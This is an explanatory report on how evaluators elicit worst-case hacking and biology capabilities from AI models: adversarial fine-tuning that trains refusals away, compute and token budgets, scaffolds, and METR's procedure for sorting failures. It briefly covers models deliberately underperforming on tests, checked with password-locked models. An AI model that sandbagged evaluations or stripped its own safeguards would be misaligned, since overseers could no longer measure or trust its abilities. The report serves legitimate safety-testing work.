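OpenAI's researchers tried to make the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as they could before its release in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an adversary with machine learning expertise, good reinforcement learning infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data, and at least $1 million for computing. This adversary couldn't build a comparable model from scratch but could give an existing one substantial further training.

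The team used the same reinforcement learning system that OpenAI uses for its reasoning models. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which reduced refusals to almost zero while preserving its general abilities. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist questions, including some about laboratory protocols in which another model had planted errors. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, which resemble the halfway checkpoint's task of finding a hidden file.

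On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the version fine-tuned on biology beat the human experts' baseline. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the fine-tuned version was still generally weaker than o3, an earlier OpenAI model that the company had rated below its High threshold.

The cybersecurity training achieved much less. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error. No version of gpt-oss solved any of the simulated network attacks without hints, and neither did o3. The team also tried supervised fine-tuning and ways of choosing among several attempts, none of which added more than four points.

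Wallace and colleagues attribute the difference to what each kind of training changed. Most of the improvement in biology came from ending the refusals and adding the browser. In the cybersecurity tests, the original model had never refused, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Its usual mistakes were general agent errors, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too soon. A little more training on hacking didn't fix these because the model had already been trained extensively in general agent skills.

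OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached the High threshold in either area, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). But the researchers listed several reasons they might not have elicited the model's full capability. Their training sets were fairly small and contained no newly discovered real-world vulnerabilities. Their scaffolds were basic, and they didn't restore the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the pretraining data.

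This result and METR's both came from models that their developers had already trained well, and both teams found only small improvements on agent tasks. Neither result supports a small budget for a raw checkpoint, which hasn't had the general training that these models received.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends adversarially fine-tuning models and then testing them before release. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) argues that defences against such fine-tuning weaken as training continues. An evaluator who stops after a few steps could therefore conclude that a defence works when it only delays an attacker.

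### Why 1% of training compute may no longer be enough

Most of the fine-tuning in Davidson and colleagues' survey took less than 1% of the original training compute, and Anthropic's first policy set its elicitation effort at about 1%. Those figures made sense when developers' own post-training used little more than that. Until recently, developers used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

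That changed around September 2024, when the methods behind reasoning models made it worthwhile to spend far more on post-training. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could expand this kind of training tenfold every four months. Starting from 1% of pretraining compute, two tenfold increases would make post-training as large as pretraining within eight months. Such growth can't last, and in September 2025 Epoch AI thought it would probably end within little more than a year.

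OpenAI's published figures on how well its base models predict text give indirect evidence of the change. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that they show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all the progress in between came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. The measurements may be unreliable, partly because they use a small amount of text. Pretraining has also improved again since GPT-5.3.

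Scale AI, which supplies training data, has seen the same shift. In Kantrowitz (2026), *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, a manager at the company said that more than half of its training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. This describes one supplier's workload, not the industry's use of compute.

A developer that gives a checkpoint 1% could therefore be testing something much weaker than its eventual product. The chess experiments in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* can help estimate the shortfall. In those experiments, every tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute added roughly the same number of points until the gains began to level off. Suppose each tenfold increase adds 8 points to the hacking score. If the developer tests with 1% but the finished model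 will get 50%, the finished model will get 50 times as much, or about 1.7 tenfold increases, so the test score would be about 14 points too low.

The same experiments suggest that the finished model will also learn faster than the checkpoint. Models with more pretraining gained more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, and a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics showed the same pattern. For the smallest of four chess models, the best share of compute to spend on reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. These models were tiny by current standards, so the direction of the results is more useful than the percentages.

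An evaluator with a lightly tuned checkpoint might make up some of the shortfall by allowing it many attempts. For the larger chess models, reinforcement learning greatly improved the success rate on a single attempt but hardly changed the chance of at least one success in 16.

A small budget may also go further in a test than in a product. Developers want their products to do almost everything, and Dwarkesh's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* describes their strategy as training on millions of tasks in thousands of simulated environments. An evaluator usually cares about one dangerous skill at a time and can concentrate the compute on it. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* adds that reinforcement learning on a few thousand maths problems can far surpass supervised training on millions of examples.

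But in the gpt-oss experiment, training on hacking challenges didn't fix the model's poor time management or its tendency to give up, and the checkpoint is likely to have these problems too. A developer can save money by focusing on hacking, but only after giving the checkpoint a reasonable amount of general agent training.

### What 0.1%, 1% and 10% would cost

Suppose training the checkpoint has taken 10^26 operations. Each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of the peak rate of an Nvidia H100, and rents for an assumed $2 an hour. One GPU-hour then provides 4 × 10^14 × 3,600, or 1.44 × 10^18, operations. Using 1% of the training compute takes 10^24 operations, or about 690,000 GPU-hours.

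The last column of the table assumes that the developer trained the model on 15 trillion tokens and that each attempt at a hacking task uses 50,000 tokens. The model writes the tokens in each attempt and is then trained on them. Writing a token takes about a third as much compute as training on one.

| Share of training compute | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Time on 10,000 GPUs | Attempts in reinforcement learning |
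|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 69,000 | $140,000 | 7 hours | 225,000 |
| 1% | 690,000 | $1.4 million | 3 days | 2.25 million |
| 10% | 6.9 million | $14 million | 29 days | 22.5 million |

These figures are optimistic for reinforcement learning, because chips often work less efficiently while a model is writing or waiting for a tool to respond. If the useful rate falls by half, the costs and times double.

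Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations takes very little compute on this scale. A thousand demonstrations of 10,000 tokens each come to 10 million tokens, less than a millionth of the original training data. One pass through them would cost under $100. If an expert needs two hours to write each one and charges $100 an hour, the writing costs $200,000. Most of the budget for this stage should therefore go to the people who write the demonstrations.

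Reinforcement learning needs both people and compute. Dwarkesh says in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that developers have a model make hundreds to thousands of attempts at each task. With 1,000 hacking tasks, 0.1% of the training compute is enough for 225 attempts at each, and 1% is enough for 2,250. With more compute than that, the developer may run out of useful tasks before it runs out of compute, and someone has to build more. The developer can avoid much of this work if it already has environments from training its previous model.

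The right share also depends on whom the test represents. At these prices, the $1 million available to a criminal group in RAND's OC3 category would buy 0.7% of the checkpoint's training compute. The seven-figure budget of OpenAI's assumed adversary would buy between 0.7% and about 7%. But if the developer wants to know what its finished product will be able to do, the relevant benchmark is its planned post-training, which could use far more than 10%.

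Before committing $14 million, the developer can test the checkpoint after spending 0.1% and again after 1%. If the score rises by 8 points between the two tests, raising spending to 10% might add about another 8 points for an extra $12.5 million. That would be worth paying if the checkpoint were 5 points below the threshold, but probably not if it were 40 points below.

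## How much scaffolding and test-time compute to allow

After fine-tuning the checkpoint, evaluators choose which tools it can use during the test, how the scaffold manages its context (the text the model can see at one time), how many tokens each attempt may use, how many attempts it gets, and how to select an answer if the attempts disagree.

### What each choice costs

A first estimate of the cost is the number of tasks multiplied by the attempts per task, the tokens per attempt and the price per token. In March 2026, UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, and that every run cost less than $60. At those prices, five attempts at each of 71 tasks (355 runs) would cost about $3,550 on average and less than $21,300 in any case.

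An agent usually rereads its history before every step, so the number of tokens it processes depends on how its context is managed. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, a 100-step run produces 100,000 tokens of new text, but the model processes about 5 million. A scaffold can reduce that total through compaction, which replaces older history with a summary.

Tools mainly require staff time to build and connect. Selecting an answer costs almost nothing when the task shows whether an attempt succeeded, as when a hacking agent finds the hidden file. Otherwise, the budget has to cover a judge. In the GPT-4 experiment by METR, formerly called ARC Evals, the reward model roughly doubled the number of tokens.

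### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. In September 2026, ARC Prize, which organises the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra with two scaffolds (also called harnesses). *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a best score of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness on the same day.

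On the Standard harness, Astra carried forward only the notes it saved. The Provider Adapter also preserved Astra's private reasoning between requests and compacted the history when it grew long. ARC Prize ran Astra on both at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost | Provider Adapter: score | Provider Adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
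| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The harness mattered more than the reasoning effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Astra with no reasoning on the Provider Adapter beat Astra with maximum reasoning on the Standard harness by 34 points. The Provider Adapter was also cheaper at every reasoning level. On games it solved with both harnesses, Astra used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter.

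OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the cause in July, based on attempts by an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Retaining the reasoning and turning on compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later showed an effect in the same direction.

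For almost any threat actor, the Provider Adapter result is more relevant. OpenAI uses both settings in ChatGPT and in its coding agent, Codex, so even a novice gets them without knowing they exist. A thief running stolen weights could also save the model's reasoning, and would only need to write or copy a compaction program.

The Standard result is better for comparing models from different companies, or successive models from one company, under the same minimal conditions. The comparison is not valid if the scores come from different harnesses. TNW found that its own coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large increase over Sol.

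The 37-point difference comes from puzzle games, so it can't be added to a hacking score. But a hacking test will probably also underestimate the agent's ability if the scaffold deletes its plans after every command.

### How to read an effort curve

An effort curve plots test score against elicitation effort, measured here in tokens per attempt. Evaluators can plot one without repeating the test at every limit. They can run each attempt up to a high limit, record how many tokens it had used when it first succeeded, and count the successes within 1 million tokens, 2 million, and so on. METR could do this afterwards because it hadn't told its agents their token limit. An agent that knows its limit might work differently under a lower one.

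The token axis should be logarithmic, so that every doubling takes up the same distance. UK AISI found that each doubling of the token limit added roughly the same number of percentage points on its cyber tasks. These results form a straight rising line on a logarithmic axis, but seem to level off on a linear one because each doubling is twice as wide as the one before.

The slope of the score curve at the token limit shows whether the limit was high enough. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* compares the score at the limit with the score at half the limit, and calls growth weak if it is below 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, or about 0.3 points per doubling.

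Comparing gains from higher token limits requires accounting for how much each limit grew. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, raising the limit from about 7.3 million tokens to 10 million, less than half a doubling, added 1.3 points. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, going from about 16 million to 30 million added 0.3. If each doubling kept adding the same number of points, a tenfold increase would add about 9 points on TerminalBench and about 1 on SWE-Bench Pro.

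### What UK AISI found as it raised token limits

In 2024, the performance of METR's GPT-4 agents had levelled off by 500,000 tokens per task, a limit METR had set to be at least ten times what an efficient solution would need. UK AISI says extra tokens rarely helped on cyber tasks either, until models released from November 2025 onwards began to use them well.

| Test | Limit per attempt | Result | Level at the limit? |
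|---|---|---|---|
| METR's GPT-4 agents, 195 tasks | 500,000 | Best agent solved 38% | Yes |
| UK AISI's narrow cyber tasks, ten models released from April 2025 to April 2026 | 50 million | About 8% of tasks solved only after 10 million tokens | No, for all ten |
| The Last Ones, Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | Average of 16 of 32 steps | No |
| The Last Ones, first Claude Mythos Preview checkpoint | 100 million | Average of 22 of 32 steps; 3 of 10 attempts completed | No |
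| The Last Ones, newer Mythos Preview checkpoint | 100 million | 6 of 10 attempts completed | Yes, near the top |

The Last Ones is a simulated attack on a company network that UK AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers the first checkpoint, and its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* covers the newer one. Two weaker models levelled off much lower. Claude Sonnet 4.5 apparently reached the limit of its ability, and UK AISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 stalled after step 11. A level curve can therefore mean either that a model can do no more or that the test has little left to measure.

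A low token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* compared the fewest tokens any agent needed for each task with the time a skilled person would take. Roughly, an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour, and billions for one that takes a week. No model completed The Last Ones with a limit below 30 million tokens. By these estimates, METR's 500,000 tokens would be enough for short tasks but not for ones that take a person hours. Evaluators can use the estimates to set their first limit, although UK AISI has checked them only for cyber and software tasks.

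The token limit also changes estimates of how fast models are improving. UK AISI measures the length of cyber task, in human time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the strongest models, raising the limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million increased that length from roughly 2 hours to 14. The trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the higher limit. The 14-hour figure is shaky because it exceeds the longest task in the suite, which took 12 hours when UK AISI described the suite in May. UK AISI still uses the 2.5 million limit to compare models over time, but acknowledges that it understates what they can do, so developers shouldn't use it to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

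Extra test-time compute doesn't help in every subject. On HealthBench, which tests medical advice, the scores of all six models levelled off within 16,000 tokens. UK AISI thinks extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit.

An effort curve also goes out of date as a model develops. The newer of the two Mythos Preview checkpoints completed The Last Ones twice as often as the older one. If the halfway checkpoint's curve is level at 5 million tokens, the finished model's may not be.

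More tokens can make up for some of the missing training. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that a model with a tenth of the training compute needs about 25 times the inference compute to reach the same score. At that rate, the halfway checkpoint would need about 2.6 times as many tokens as the finished model, ignoring any difference in post-training. The estimate is probably too low for a long hacking task, since larger models gain more from each token on long, hard tasks.

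### When to stop raising the limit

To decide whether to keep raising the token limit, evaluators can take the points gained from the last doubling and multiply them by the number of further doublings the threat actor could afford. If the result is smaller than the distance to the threshold, more tokens are unlikely to take the model across it. Otherwise, evaluators should double the limit again, stopping when the model reaches the threshold or the limit reaches the most the actor could spend.

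Suppose a hacking test has 100 tasks with five attempts at each, tokens cost $1 per million, and the threshold is a score of 50%. Attempts stop when they succeed, so raising the token limit adds cost only for attempts that haven't succeeded.

| Token limit | Score | Points added | Extra cost, at most | Extra cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 20% | – | $500 | – |
| 2 million | 26% | 6 | $400 | $67 |
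| 4 million | 32% | 6 | $740 | $123 |
| 8 million | 37% | 5 | $1,360 | $272 |
| 16 million | 41% | 4 | $2,520 | $630 |
| 32 million | 43% | 2 | $4,720 | $2,360 |
| 64 million | 43.4% | 0.4 | $9,120 | $22,800 |

An amateur in RAND's OC1 category has $1,000, enough for a single attempt of a billion tokens. At 32 million tokens, the amateur could afford about five more doublings. If each added 2 percentage points, the total gain would be 10 points, more than the 7 needed to reach the threshold, so the evaluators continue. At 64 million tokens, four more doublings at 0.4 points each would add only 1.6 points, and the threshold is 6.6 points away, so the evaluators can stop. The doubling from 32 to 64 million tokens added only two successes in 500 attempts, but without it the evaluators couldn't have ruled out the amateur reaching the threshold.

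The same curve isn't enough to settle the decision for a criminal group with $1 million. The group could afford about 14 more doublings, which would add 5.6 points at the latest rate. One more late success among the 500 attempts would raise the gain to 8.4 points and change the decision. The evaluators should double the limit again or treat the model as having crossed the threshold.

This rule assumes that later doublings won't add more than the last one did, which can be wrong for tasks that yield nothing until an agent has worked for a long time. Evaluators should look at how failed attempts ended. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 92% to 100% of unsolved attempts on three benchmarks ended because the model kept repeating similar answers. On TerminalBench, more than a third ran out of tokens instead, so a higher limit was more likely to help.

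The security company Irregular, which worked with UK AISI on the March study, suggests another guide: the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This figure is high at a very low token limit because few attempts succeed. It falls as the limit rises, then climbs again when the extra tokens mostly prolong hopeless attempts. The lowest point is what an economical attacker would pay per success. It is a poor place to end a test for a dangerous capability, because an attacker with one valuable target may be willing to pay much more.

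### A level curve may reflect the scaffold

On the Standard harness, Astra gained 4.5 points when its reasoning effort rose from high to extra high, and 3.4 more at maximum. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* says that scores typically level off as reasoning effort increases. Astra scored 98.6% at the same maximum effort on the other harness, although extrapolating from its Standard scores would have suggested a ceiling not far above 63%. Strands Agents claims an even larger difference for Claude Opus 5, which it says scored 99.95% with its software, compared with 30.16% on the leaderboard. That is a vendor's claim about its own product, so it deserves less weight than ARC Prize's comparison.

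How a test divides its tokens can have a similar effect. HealthBench scores barely changed when *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* gave models more tokens in one long attempt. Dividing the same total among ten separate attempts and counting the best raised the share of cases above a set threshold from 50% to 78%.

Whether several short attempts beat one long attempt depends on the model and the token budget. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, ten short attempts did better only when the total budget was about 9 million tokens or more, and three of the newer models did worse with ten short attempts even at 10 million. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* found that newer models generally gained less from starting again. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. All four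 kept improving as the budget grew, but at the largest budgets, extending a long run helped less than spending the same extra tokens on repeated independent attempts.

When a curve levels off, evaluators can retry a sample of the unsolved tasks with a different scaffold and with several fresh attempts. This takes much less compute than repeating the whole test. If neither change helps, the plateau is better evidence that the model has reached its limit, although a third scaffold could still do better.

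### When the best of many runs is a real gain

As with Anthropic's old 10% pass mark, repeated attempts help an attacker who can recognise a success. But if someone asks for 20 laboratory procedures, only one is sound, and they can't tell which, they have a 5% chance of choosing it.

Evaluators should therefore select answers in a way that the actor could copy. If the actor can check each result, evaluators can count the best attempt. If not, they can use a vote, a judging model or a person with the actor's level of knowledge, and count only the answer selected. Feedback during the test should also match what the actor would get. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, letting models submit further answers added 25 points when they received feedback on whether each one was right, but 9 when they didn't. An attacker trying an exploit gets that kind of feedback from the target,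 while a novice reading a laboratory procedure does not.

Repeated attempts use up tokens, and they can also alert the defender. UK AISI notes that its simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. On a defended network, a failed attempt might lead the owner to close the weakness before the next one.

A different error arises when evaluators try many set-ups and report the best score. Suppose 20 scaffolds each have a long-run success rate of 30%, and evaluators run each one once on 100 tasks. The scores will vary by chance, and the highest will average about 39%. An attacker who copies the top-scoring scaffold should expect a success rate of 30%. Evaluators can correct the error by running that scaffold again on new tasks and reporting only the second score.

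In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) measured this bias when choosing the best of 21 models for each question. It inflated estimated accuracy by up to 8.7% with ten or fewer answers per model, and shrank as the number of answers grew. After correcting for it, they still found that selecting among models and repeated answers removed 82% of the errors made by the best single model. The 82% figure assumes a judge that is always right and costs nothing. A hacker who can test whether an exploit works comes close to having such a judge, but few other actors do.

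### The case for testing the best case

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue that average scores are the wrong measure for early warning. An average needs many cheap, repeatable tasks, which keeps token limits low. To find out what the strongest agents can do, they prefer to give an agent a few long tasks in real settings, with generous resources and help past incidental obstacles. A capability that appears only in good conditions now may soon be widespread, so even one success gives institutions some time to prepare.

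In one case, an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store with one avoidable human intervention, after it forgot where some login details were. The project cost about $1,000, but developing the app took only $25 worth of tokens. Nearly all the rest was spent checking whether Apple had finished its review. An evaluator who looked only at the total would have badly overestimated what it costs to repeat the work.

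The argument is strong for dangerous capabilities, because an attacker may need to succeed only once. But a single success doesn't show how many attempts the next one will take. Kapoor and colleagues recommend reporting the success rate for a given budget, or over many attempts, alongside the best result where possible. A small number of runs leaves the success rate very uncertain. The first Mythos Preview checkpoint's 3 completions in 10 attempts are compatible with a true success rate between about 7% and 65%, and five failures in a row don't rule out a rate as high as 45%.

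More attempts narrow that range, and evaluators can save money by concentrating them on tasks whose results are still unclear. UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a free tool that keeps running tasks with uncertain scores and stops the others. In a typical evaluation with 200 questions, each repeated ten times, the method in *Knowing When to Stop* removed between 57% and 97% of the planned runs without changing the overall conclusions. It stops less readily for weak models, where a rare success matters most. A test of the halfway checkpoint needs the same caution. Evaluators can use the compute saved on easy tasks for longer attempts at the hard ones.

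## Spending the budget and deciding when to stop

The evaluators of the halfway checkpoint can now estimate what fine-tuning, tools and tokens will cost. They still have to decide what order to use them in, which of the model's failures to work on, and when to accept the score. METR's 2024 elicitation guidelines give a procedure for making these decisions. The guidelines were informed guesses that METR had not yet tried in a full evaluation, but it later tested parts of the method on GPT-4o.

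METR allowed a small team one month, assuming the team was already set up and had experience of such evaluations. It based this limit on what developers might tolerate, since nobody had measured how long good elicitation takes. METR considered a month a reasonable time to pause a release or a further round of training. It also wanted each evaluation to cost less than $2 million. A developer running ten a year would then spend up to $20 million, and METR thought spending much more than that could strain the smallest leading developers.

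### The procedure

1. **Basic tuning and tools.** The evaluators fine-tune the model at least enough to follow instructions, use tools and act as an agent. They give it the best scaffold they have, with a command line, step-by-step reasoning and a way to manage tasks too long for its context. If there are several versions of the model or scaffold, they use the one that scores highest.
2. **Work on a development set.** They run the agent on practice tasks, look for the main causes of failure, try to remove them and run it again.
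3. **Sorting.** They sort the failures by how easily more elicitation could fix them, which determines what they do about each one.
4. **The final test.** They run the agent on held-out tasks, which nobody used during the tuning. They correct the easily fixable failures and leave the rest.
5. **Checks.** They look for signs that the score is misleading.
6. **A signed report.** They explain why the agent fell short in each imperfect test run, list any warning signs, and sign the two declarations about the budget and the allowance.

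In *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), an AXRP podcast interview, METR's Barnes contrasts this approach with a benchmark, which is usually just a data set. Under METR's approach, evaluators have to fix the failures that have easy solutions on the development set before they run the final test.

The checks in step 5 mostly compare the results with what a working test should produce. An agent should succeed almost every time on the easiest tasks and almost never on the hardest. If it often fails easy tasks, the elicitation is probably poor, and if it solves a few very hard ones, a lucky guess may be enough to pass them. Evaluators should also run the whole procedure on a reference model, such as GPT-4, to see whether its score is reasonable. They may have to exclude or repeat some runs, but if doing so lowers the total score significantly, METR treats it as evidence that someone is gaming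 the test.

### Three kinds of failure

Spurious failures have little to do with the model's underlying ability. For example, an agent may submit an answer without checking it, even though it has plenty of tokens left. A reminder in the scaffold or a little fine-tuning can fix this, and the same fix should work on almost any set of tasks. Evaluators should correct every spurious failure, including those in the final test.

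Real failures, such as incorrect reasoning about a difficult technical concept, have no obvious fix. More elicitation might help, but nobody can tell in advance whether it will. Evaluators should make an honest attempt to reduce these failures on the development set, then leave any that appear in the final test uncorrected.

Tradeoffs are failures that are easy to fix on one task but may need the opposite fix on another. For example, an agent might spend so many tokens checking its steps that it runs out before finishing. Telling it to check less would help on that task but could hurt on one where a single mistake causes failure. Evaluators can correct tradeoffs in the final test, as they would spurious failures, or they can work on them beforehand and not correct any that remain during the test.

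METR suggests three signs that a bad habit is spurious:

- An attentive person with no expertise in the subject could notice and correct it.
- GPT-4 could learn to recognise it accurately.
- It keeps recurring, mostly in the same direction.

The problem is spurious if the agent always assumes the task is easier than it is, but real if the agent sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates how many tokens an approach will need.

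A failure caused by missing knowledge can be spurious or real. It is spurious if the same text in every prompt, such as today's date or an explanation of the tools, would supply the knowledge, and real if the agent needs a different hint for each task. The halfway checkpoint's unreadable commands are a formatting problem, so that failure is spurious.

### How sorting changes a score

Suppose the evaluators have fine-tuned the checkpoint and run it once on each of ten held-out hacking tasks, and it found the hidden file in two. This invented log covers the other eight tasks.

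| Task | Why the run failed | Kind | What the evaluators do | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | The scaffold cut off the end of the instructions | Spurious | Fix the bug and run the task again | Success |
| 4 | The model refused to attack the server | Spurious | Remove the refusal and continue | Failure, because it then misunderstands the encryption |
| 5 | It wrote a plan for a human to carry out | Spurious | Correct the prompt and run the task again | Success |
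| 6 | It submitted a guess with most of its tokens left | Spurious | Go back one step and continue | Success |
| 7 | It misunderstood the flaw it needed to exploit | Real | Leave it | Failure |
| 8 | It forgot a password it had found earlier | Real | Leave it | Failure |
| 9 | It ran out of tokens while double-checking | Tradeoff | Leave it, because the fix from the development set didn't carry over | Failure |
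| 10 | The browser couldn't display this site's login page | Tradeoff | Leave it, for the same reason | Failure |

The raw score is 20%, and the corrected score is 50%. METR also allows evaluators to count a spurious failure as a success without running the task again. Doing that for all four would give 60%, because the evaluators would never discover that the model couldn't handle the encryption in task 4. If they had also decided to correct the tradeoffs, the score could have reached 80%. They have to make that decision while working on the development set, so they can't choose the option with the most convenient final score.

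Rerunning a failed task after a fix also gives the agent a second chance at everything else in the task, so an agent that succeeds 30% of the time would gain some successes even if the fix did nothing. Continuing from the point of failure reduces this problem. After fixing a bug that affects every task, evaluators can rerun the whole set, including the tasks the agent had already solved.

### What patching saves

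The guidelines are meant to let evaluators measure what a model could do after moderate elicitation without doing all of that work first. Suppose training away a recurring error costs $10,000 in data and staff time, while correcting one run by hand takes an hour and costs $100. If the error affects 30 runs, correcting them costs $3,000. Training becomes cheaper only above 100 runs, unless the developer can reuse the improvement on the finished model.

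METR's GPT-4o evaluation shows how many failures patching might affect. Trained annotators picked out the most important mistake in each of 152 failed runs. METR then classified 78 of the mistakes as spurious, 68 as real and 6 as tradeoffs.

METR also patched ten failed runs in which the agent had jumped to an unsupported conclusion. Staff returned to the point of the mistake, had the model generate several next actions, and used the first one without that mistake. The model still generated every action, so the staff weren't solving the task for it. Four of the ten runs then succeeded. Of the other six, three got stuck repeating the same or nearly the same action until they ran out of tokens.

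If patching typically rescues four in ten runs, patching all 78 spurious failures would rescue about 31, and counting them all as successes would overcount successes by about 47. This estimate is rough, because a sample of ten runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 12% and 74%, and METR had picked a mistake it expected to be easy to fix. But it gives evaluators a reason to patch a sample before counting a whole group as successes. If the model stays below the threshold even when they count the whole group, they don't need to patch any.

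Patching saves engineering work but requires a lot of reading. A test with 100 tasks, five attempts at each and a 20% success rate produces 400 failed runs. At 20 minutes each, reading them would take one person 133 hours, or more than three working weeks. METR acknowledges that its method is labour-intensive, but a model can do some of the sorting. GPT-4 Turbo, which was weaker than GPT-4o, recognised the unsupported conclusion in all 20 cases METR showed it.

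### The five largest causes

Evaluators could keep improving an agent indefinitely, so METR gives them a stopping rule for the development set. Before stopping, they must fix or patch every spurious failure. They must also either address all the major types of failure, or address the five most important and find that new types then appear. Addressing a real failure means making a serious attempt to fix it, even if the attempt fails.

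The GPT-4o results give some support for stopping at five. METR used 17 categories of mistake, and the five most common accounted for 113 of the 152 failures.

| Type of mistake | Failed runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Bad reasoning about what to do next | 43 | 28% |
| A seriously flawed plan | 25 | 16% |
| Submitting an answer too early | 18 | 12% |
| Bad code | 15 | 10% |
| Misunderstanding the result of an action | 12 | 8% |
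| The other 12 types together | 39 | 26% |

Each type after the first five caused about three failures on average, so fixing one completely would rescue at most about 2% of the failed runs. But this figure depends on how finely the evaluators divide failures into types. "Bad reasoning" could cover several problems that need different fixes, and a team that wanted to stop early could define five narrow types and address only those. Evaluators should therefore define the types before they begin the work.

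A flat effort curve can show that extra tokens have stopped helping, while the five-cause rule is about staff effort. To sign the declaration about the budget, evaluators only have to rule out known methods that would predictably bring large gains, not every possible trick. METR accepts the risk that if another team tried 100 strategies, one of them might produce a large gain within a week. It considers a month of unsuccessful effort moderately good evidence that nobody else will make huge gains without a lot of work.

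The final test needs its own stopping rule because results can vary a lot between identical runs. Suppose the evaluators need to be 95% confident that the model is below the threshold, but after one run of each task the confidence interval still includes it. METR says they can either rerun every task until the whole interval is below the threshold or treat the model as having crossed it. If they keep running tasks, they have to correct the interval for early stopping, because each extra look at the results is another chance to stop on a misleadingly low score.

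These rules also assume that the model is not deliberately underperforming. As an optional check, METR suggests running the procedure on a password-locked model, like those in the fine-tuning experiments, to see whether the lock changes its final score.

### Overfitting to the development set

When evaluators work on the same tasks for weeks, some of their fixes will suit only those tasks. For instance, if the tasks involve finding a hidden file that is often in a backup folder, evaluators might write a prompt that tells the agent to look there first. This raises the development score, but on a server without a backup folder the agent wastes its first steps. Evaluators can detect the problem by testing the agent on a held-out set of tasks.

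| Agent | Development set | Held-out set |
|---|---|---|
| Before elicitation | 20% | 18% |
| After general fixes | 45% | 41% |
| After more fixes aimed at particular tasks | 65% | 33% |

The held-out scores show that the last round of fixes made the agent worse at other tasks. Someone who saw only the development scores would keep making fixes. The 65% overestimates the agent's general ability, while the 33% underestimates what the model could do with a better agent. METR recommends that evaluators who suspect overfitting also test an agent fitted less closely to the development set, which here would recover the 41%.

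A gap between the two sets could come from overfitting or from harder held-out tasks. Comparing the scores from before elicitation helps to tell which. In the example, those scores were almost equal, so the later gap must come mainly from the fixes. Different kinds of failure on the two sets also suggest overfitting.

Evaluators can't keep checking the held-out set while they work, because choosing the agent that scores best on it would gradually fit the agent to those tasks too. METR suggests adding a separate set of training tasks, which the team can use to collect fine-tuning data and experiment freely. The team can then use the development set to see whether the improvements carry over, and save the held-out set for the end.

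Despite this separation, METR allows corrections for spurious failures in the final test because the same fixes should work on almost any other tasks. A browser fix for one unusual website wouldn't generalize in this way, and METR doesn't count such a problem as an ordinary bug, even though it looks like one.

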